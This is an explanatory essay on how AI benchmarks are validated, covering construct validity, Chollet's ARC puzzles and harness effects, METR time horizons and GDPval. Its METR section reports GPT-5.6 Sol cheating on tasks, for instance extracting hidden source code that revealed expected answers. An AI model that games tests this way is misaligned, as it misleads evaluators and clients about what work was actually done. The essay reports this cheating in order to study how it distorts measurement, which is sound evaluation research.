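Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how far the builders of language-model benchmarks meet these demands. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. A language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read the 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

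Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure. The reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed, which comes to about 41% of all the benchmarks. They judged the other 47.8% to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its target.

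These percentages are approximate. Usually one expert reviewed each paper, and when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, about a fifth of the papers gave no definition, and disagreements between reviewers seem unlikely to account for that.

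Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first is to define the phenomenon precisely and state what the benchmark leaves out. If people disagree about a word, a builder can choose one meaning and say so, or at least rule something out, for example by stating that repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning. The second is to measure only that phenomenon. About 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model that reasoned correctly could lose marks for formatting its answer wrongly.

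They also recommend choosing items that represent the task. At least 27% of the benchmarks included items partly because they were easy to get. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's success on AIME therefore doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers. The remaining recommendations are to state the limits of reused datasets, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics (only 16% did), study the mistakes models make, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

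They use GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems. Its builders also described it as a probe of informal reasoning, and noted that the difficulty comes from both reading and logic. A model could fail by misreading a sentence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from one it read correctly, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

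### A bias question that tests reading

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, has the same difficulty in a more serious form. In one of its questions, described by the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, John and Mary are going to the gym, and the model must choose who is stronger: John, Mary, or "we don't know". The passage doesn't mention age or build, so the right answer is "we don't know". The benchmark counts the answer "John" as a sign of gender bias.

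Koyejo, who co-wrote a recent study of BBQ, objects to this reasoning. A prejudiced model that detects the trick will choose the neutral answer and pass, while an unprejudiced model that misses it will guess and may be marked as biased.

A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose a model notices with probability r that the passage leaves the question open, and then gives the right answer. Otherwise it chooses John with probability b and Mary with probability 1 − b. Both names are wrong, so

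accuracy = r

and b, which is the bias, has dropped out entirely. A model that notices 95% of the time and otherwise always says "John" scores 95%. Another notices only 70% of the time but picks John and Mary equally often, and it scores 70%. The first looks much fairer, although it follows the stereotype whenever it guesses.

This is a simplification, because a strong stereotype might itself stop a model from noticing that information is missing, and accuracy would then reflect some bias. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that developers more commonly report accuracy, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

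### Convergent and discriminant validity

Desai and colleagues looked for this kind of mistake across 56 benchmarks, using two checks adapted from psychology. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs agree less. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out these checks in 1959 and added a comparison of methods. If a psychologist measures shyness and honesty, each with a questionnaire and with reports from friends, the two measures of shyness should agree. If the shyness questionnaire instead agrees best with the honesty questionnaire, the scores probably reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

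Benchmarks are harder to check in this way because there is rarely an established test to compare a new one with. Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks, sorted by what the builders said they measured. Four groups covered capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven covered safety, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and dropped eight, four because they barely separated the models and four because their results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order).

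Models that did well on one test of a capability, such as reasoning, generally did well on other tests of it. But the tests hardly distinguished one capability from another, except for summarisation. A reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test as well as it did with another reasoning test. So a company that reports high scores for both reasoning and knowledge may have measured much the same thing twice.

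Within the groups of safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, agreement between model rankings was often close to zero or negative. A buyer who chose the least biased model on one test could easily have chosen a different model on another.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on how they scored answers. Some used multiple-choice questions, some compared free answers with a fixed text, and others had a language model judge them. In a sample of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Similarly, a bias benchmark's results for gender resembled its own results for race more than they resembled another benchmark's results for gender.

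Desai and colleagues compared how strongly BBQ accuracy correlated with the reasoning benchmarks and with the other bias benchmarks. On average, its correlations with the reasoning benchmarks were stronger by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy was more like a reasoning score than a bias score. This is weak evidence on its own, since the most capable models may also be the ones whose developers worked hardest to remove bias, but it is fairly convincing when combined with a reading of the questions.

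Over-refusal benchmarks, which measure a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests, were among the benchmarks that did not look worse under these checks. They are meant to catch a fault that ordinary refusal tests miss. The results support this, since models that score well on refusal tend to score badly on over-refusal.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examine safety tests across ten languages. They show that the usual score, the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, mixes the model's own weakness with the difficulty of the request and sometimes with a bad translation.

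Correlations can't replace a definition. If two bias tests disagree, one of them may be faulty, or both may be sound tests of different things that people call bias. They may also measure different parts of one concept. The Apgar score, which doctors use to rate the health of newborn babies, adds up five signs that need not go together, and it isn't generally considered invalid for that reason. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell a failure of measurement from a disagreement about the concept, because benchmark builders so often leave the concept vague.

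### Whether work can wait for a definition

One objection is that defining the target and arguing for each claim takes too long. John Pierce told speech engineers to wait for the science, but they succeeded because they went ahead without it. Psychologists have studied intelligence for over a century without agreeing on what it is. If developers had to settle the meaning of "reasoning" before testing it, they would never test it, and people would use the models anyway.

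Some testing theorists share this impatience. Lissitz and Samuelsen argued in 2007 that Messick had included too much in construct validity, and that a test can be valid for a purpose simply because it is useful for that purpose. Salaudeen and colleagues adapt this position to AI. If scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad reliably predict how well models answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, someone who needs help with linear algebra can use the scores without deciding whether the Olympiad measures mathematical reasoning or only pattern recognition.

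Proponents reply that validity comes in degrees, so a flawed test can still support a modest claim. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a claim concerns a criterion, such as an exam result, or a construct, such as reasoning ability, and whether the test measured it directly. The wider the gap between the test and the claim, the more evidence they require. They apply this to GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a model can answer such questions mainly requires evidence that the set covers the subjects properly and that the result would hold in other settings. The claim that the score predicts results in a doctoral exam can be checked by comparing the two. The claim that the model has general reasoning abilities requires evidence that the score reflects reasoning and not, for instance, a good memory.

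Some of these checks also take less work than they sound. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, but they published their results, so someone building a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles. Such work is easier when researchers publish a model's answer to each question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider this essential for any science of AI evaluation. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, is a tool for auditing benchmarks question by question.

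This answers the objection as far as criteria are concerned. The speech engineers are not really a counterexample, because they claimed to have reduced the number of wrongly transcribed words, a criterion they had measured, and they didn't need a theory of language to make that claim.

Narrowing a claim is less satisfactory when people care about the construct. A developer can truthfully say that its model declined 98% of the harmful requests in a test, but the public wants to know whether the model is safe and will probably take the statement to mean that it is. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) observe that GPQA, a respected benchmark, is often used to support inflated claims about reasoning. They advise officials to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Asking these questions may keep officials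 from believing inflated claims, but it won't establish whether the model can reason.

For that, the method relies on Cronbach and Meehl's network of relations between constructs and observations. Psychologists have worked on theirs for decades. In the Wechsler intelligence tests, for example, general intelligence divides into narrower abilities, each linked to particular tasks. We have no good reason to assume that a language model's abilities divide in the same way. Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit network for AI is vital but still missing.

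## The view that the goal needs a formal definition

Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he judged the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on how often the interrogator guessed wrong.

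The drawback is that each interrogator decides what counts as convincing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, calls the game useless for driving progress because it leaves judging intelligence to people who have no clear definition of it either. He adds that Turing meant it mainly as a device in a philosophical argument. Chollet wants a definition precise enough to write as a formula, and benchmarks built from it. Without one, he argues, researchers fall back on definitions that nobody has stated or examined, such as the idea that a machine is intelligent if it beats people at a difficult game.

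### How to buy skill

Chess was long the favourite example of such a game. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, listed the abilities people seemed to use in chess, including search, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of them, and researchers learned little from it about human thought, or about anything except similar board games.

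Chollet traces the mistake to a difference in how people and machines can acquire skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would also be useful for other things. Skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in people. A machine's builders can instead put their own knowledge of the game into the program, or give it so much practice that it rarely encounters a new situation.

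His example of the second way is a program that stores every situation it has encountered, each with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies that response. With unlimited practice data, this program could play any video game well, yet it would have almost no ability to play a different game. OpenAI Five, which beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, had trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

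Skill at a task that the builders know in advance shows little about intelligence, however hard the task is. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

### The definition in symbols

Slightly simplified, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [v × s × expected value of G / (P + E)]

Here v is how much people value success at a task and s is the skill level required. G is the difficulty of generalising from the training examples to the test, P is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and E is the experience it gains in training. The expected value is an average over the system's possible courses of training, and a course that fails to reach the required skill adds nothing.

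The last three quantities are amounts of information. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, and H(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can use y. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and B the system before training. Then

G = H(S | T, B) / H(S)

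P = (H(S) − H(S | B)) / H(S)

G is the share of the solution that someone who already had T and B would still have to supply. P is the share that the system contained from the start. E uses the same scale and adds up the task-relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task where G is 0.5, and both start with P at 0.1. One needs 0.4 of experience and the other 0.9. Leaving v and s aside, the first scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the second scores 0.5/1.0 = 0.5. Deep Blue would score close to zero on chess, no matter how well it plays, because its builders had put the solution into B, which makes G close to zero. Practice that covers every situation in the test has the same effect, because T is then already a solution.

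The formula has two limits as a guide to measurement. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every x. It also depends on v, which is a judgment about which tasks matter. Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective. He bases it on tasks that people do and rejects a single scale for all possible minds. The formula doesn't settle disagreements about which tasks matter, but it lets people see that v is the term they disagree about.

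### What the ARC puzzles include

Along with the definition, Chollet published a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must draw the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another, it is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. ARC had 1,000 puzzles, including 200 in a private test set, and people could solve most of the 1,000 without practice.

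| Part of the definition | How the 2019 puzzles handle it |
| --- | --- |
| Skill (s) | The whole grid must be right within three tries |
| Value (v) | Every puzzle counts equally |
| Prior knowledge (P) | The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, but the score takes no account of what else a system knows |
| Experience (E) | Each puzzle comes with a few examples, but the score takes no account of earlier training |
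| Difficulty of generalising (G) | The test puzzles are new to the system and its builders, but nobody has measured how far they differ from the public ones |

The score is the share of puzzles solved. It does not include the ratio G / (P + E), which is central to the definition. Two systems that each solve 80% of the puzzles get the same score, even if one practised on a hundred similar puzzles and the other on a hundred million.

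Chollet acknowledged much of this. He wrote that ARC did not quantify generalisation, that nobody had shown whether its scores predict anything else, and that its puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He also thought the format was too rigid, and suggested letting the solver ask for more examples and scoring it by how much feedback it needed.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

When ARC appeared in 2019, Chollet knew of no machine-learning technique that could make meaningful progress on it. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and leading models scored in the single digits that spring. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, roughly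 matching the earlier records, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

*ARC-AGI-3*, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the aim is by trying things. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are for official tests and 55 are for a competition. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation that runs the tests called ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019.

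The scoring changed as well. At launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes, the score for each completed level was

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Each action is a piece of experience with the game, so the test now measures part of E. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

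The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The next scores were 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

These scores may not all be on the same scale. The human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a player near the median and allows scores of up to 115% on a level. But if the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, the new baseline would only quadruple a score, raising 0.37% to about 1.5%, so most of the rise must have another cause.

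### Where the system ends

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games on the same day. The difference was in the harness, the software around the model during a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, with different amounts of reasoning allowed:

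| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than its best result in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

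ARC Prize had a good reason to be wary of harnesses. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. In Chollet's terms, the engineers had produced skill by adding prior knowledge.

OpenAI's adapter is harder to dismiss in this way, because preserving a model's reasoning adds no knowledge of any particular game. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (OpenAI, 2026), published before Astra's release, describes a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

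A comparison with people doesn't settle which harness is fairer. The people ARC Prize tested could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which a model in the Standard harness can do only through its notes. But unlike the model, they had no scratch pad.

The definition leaves this open because the formula refers to "the system" and Chollet does not specify which software belongs to it. Astra scores 62.7% if the system is the model with a notebook, and 99.9% if the system includes the memory that OpenAI built for the model. Both figures are correct, and someone has to choose between them before the formula can be applied to Astra. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and now publishes both results.

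Other benchmarks share ARC's problem. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It recommends using a common harness to compare models and the best available product to find the limit of what AI can do. This is sensible advice, but it means that a score always describes a model and its harness together.

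### A definition based on human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of data on how results on different mental tests correlate. The list has ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. Each counts for 10% of the AGI score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

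GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can replace any that models may have memorised.

The two definitions can easily rate the same system differently. Suppose a company trains a model on vast amounts of mathematics until it matches an educated adult at the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it ten points for mathematics. Chollet would ask how much training that took, and might give it little credit. A model that learned each new game quickly and forgot it overnight could do very well on ARC-AGI-3 but would lose ten points for long-term memory.

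Combining the scores into one number also requires choosing how to average them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate in every area, and compares models under different kinds of average. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, is zero because one of the scores is zero. A reader could use the same test results to call GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it.

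The underlying theory is about people, in whom these abilities tend to be correlated. As the work on construct validity pointed out, a language model's abilities may not be correlated in the same way, so a test that measures memory in people may measure something else in a model. Chollet's definition avoids this problem but is narrower. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC may measure only an aptitude for its own kind of puzzle.

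### Two readings of the redesigns

ARC's history gives some support to the view that a definition leads to better tests. In 2019, Chollet proposed scoring a solver by the feedback it needs, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does. He derived the proposal from his formal definition years before any model made it urgent. Without the definition, the designers might have just made the grids larger.

The less favourable reading is that none of the tests measured what the definition describes. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored above 90% on each of the first two versions of ARC but only 7.8% on games that untrained people can finish. The harness caused part of that failure, but the model still fell far short of people when OpenAI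 preserved its reasoning. The first two versions evidently did not measure how well a model learns in unfamiliar surroundings.

ARC Prize said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By its count, Astra in the adapter used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, and it calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". But it still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are narrow in scope, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike the real world. Its next benchmark may test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

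This caution is justified, but it also shows that the percentages are a poor measure of the distance to AGI. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so scores on each new version start low. A rise from 0.37% to 62.7% in under six months is a large improvement on these games, but it does not mean that AI has covered 62.7% of the distance to general intelligence.

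It is also unclear how much of the rise reflects more efficient learning. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. But Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder describes some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks the pattern fits training on that type of game, although his test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model.

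Under Chollet's formula, such training would raise P or E and lower G, so a model could score higher without being more intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions during the game but not what it practised beforehand. The definition was meant to separate efficient learning from skill gained through prior knowledge or practice, but outsiders can't make that distinction without knowing what the model trained on.

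## The view that finished work should be measured, not abilities

An employer who wants a bug fixed doesn't need to know whether the model learns quickly or had already practised on a million similar bugs. Some researchers therefore try to measure how much useful work AI systems do, rather than abilities such as reasoning. People can agree on whether a program runs and roughly how long a programmer would have taken to write it, even if they never agree on what reasoning is.

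Measuring finished work could also provide better units, such as hours of work or dollars, which mean something outside the test. On most benchmarks, the size of a gain depends on which items the builders chose. Suppose a mathematics test has 300 problems, and a new model masters one technique that solves 60 of them. Its score rises by 20 points. If only 15 of the 300 problems were of that kind, the same advance would add 5 points. A graph of scores over time can therefore show a leap or a plateau that comes entirely from the choice of problems. The scores may still rank the models correctly, but nobody can tell from them how much better at mathematics a model with 50% is than one with 30%.

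### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longest, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals attempting most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needed one hour and another needed four, it counts as a two-hour task (the square root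 of 1 × 4). If a task had no usable time, the researchers estimated one.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%.

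Suppose a model has a 60-minute horizon and an invented β of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 1.2 and the success rate is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, which are about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon. This β is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

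A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much sooner. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on any particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

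From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR has since extended its tests and published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

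Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. Small choices in the analysis matter more when failures are few. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

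### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a perfectly fitted curve needs someone to decide which attempts succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

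| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR discarded the attempts and so had no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

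Anyone who wants to measure finished work has a good reason to prefer the 11.3-hour estimate from METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. A client who pays for a program and receives a trick that fools the tests hasn't received the program. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the estimate may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The estimate depends on both the model's skill and its tendency to cheat, which METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect. A different prompt could therefore change the horizon without making the model better at programming.

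### How the tasks differ from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgment it can require. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake is rarely penalized. The environment rarely changes unless the model changes it, whereas an office also changes as other people work.

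To see how much this matters, the team scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR should have led with the results on messy tasks. None of the models in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that a graph of those results would never have become famous.

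He objects even more strongly to the human completion times. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task in its main set. METR recruited the participants largely through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so slower work earned more, although there were bonuses for speed.

In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors responds to critics without naming Witkin, agreeing that people read too much precision into the horizons but defending the long-run trend. If every human time were three times too long, correcting the error would cut every horizon to a third but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with task length would change the doubling time, but the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the shortest times were right and the longest were twice what they should be, the true range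 would still be about 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be off by only about 8%.

This is a good defence of the trend over six years, but not of claims about a single year. *How to game the METR plot* observes that in 2025 the best models progressed through horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. The METR author also reports a colleague's worry that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so the apparent acceleration in 2025 could partly reflect bad estimates.

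Contamination could also make a trend misleading, if newer models had memorised more of the answers. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in METR's main set and found that 11 had public solutions. Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem in one small test by giving three models five recent issues from METR's own code, which the models could not have seen. The results were compatible with the main curve, but five issues are too few to settle much.

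More recent evidence suggests that the gap between tidy and messy work is still large. The November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with figures OpenAI released about its own use of AI. He writes that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart would predict.

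### Whose hours, and whose dollars

A task's length in hours also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve the five issues from METR's code as its maintainers did. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR's horizons correspond to the contractor's time, since the people it timed had little background knowledge of the projects. A company that already employs a maintainer would care more about how long the maintainer takes.

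Measuring a task in hours also doesn't show how much it is worth. The METR author warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work a company can automate, partly because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out. Pricing the tasks doesn't solve this. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it, and the METR author doesn't know why.

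METR has also tried counting costs directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

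This is closer to what a buyer wants to know, because it also counts the resources spent on failed ideas. But the contest is scored by time, and most jobs have no measure that simple.

### GDPval's comparison with experts

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert opinion instead of timing. It covers 44 well-paid occupations that people practise mostly at a computer, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

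For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human expert's or better. This result is from 2025, so it doesn't measure how well today's models perform.

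The score was also further from equality with the experts than it looks, because a tie counts in the model's favour. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%.

GDPval covers far more kinds of work than METR's tasks and includes qualities that no program can score. But the standard depends on the judges, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Claude did especially well on appearance and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, so a client who cared only about correct figures might have preferred GPT-5. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and formatting raised its win rate by five points.

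Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each request in GDPval states precisely what to do, whereas people at work often have to find that out. Models did worse when they were given less context. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on knowledge nobody has written down.

The team also estimated what a model could save an expert who tries it, checks the result, and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. For example, suppose a task takes seven hours, checking takes one, and 47.6% of the model's attempts are acceptable. The expected time is

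1 + 0.524 × 7 ≈ 4.7 hours

which saves about a third. This assumes that the expert notices every bad result. It also assumes that people can tell when using a model will help, which researchers have tested on working programmers.

### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The trial measured how long each task took, including any corrections after other developers had reviewed the code. It did not count lines of code or commits (saved batches of changes), because AI can produce longer code, or developers can split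 the same work into smaller pieces, without anyone getting more done.

The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

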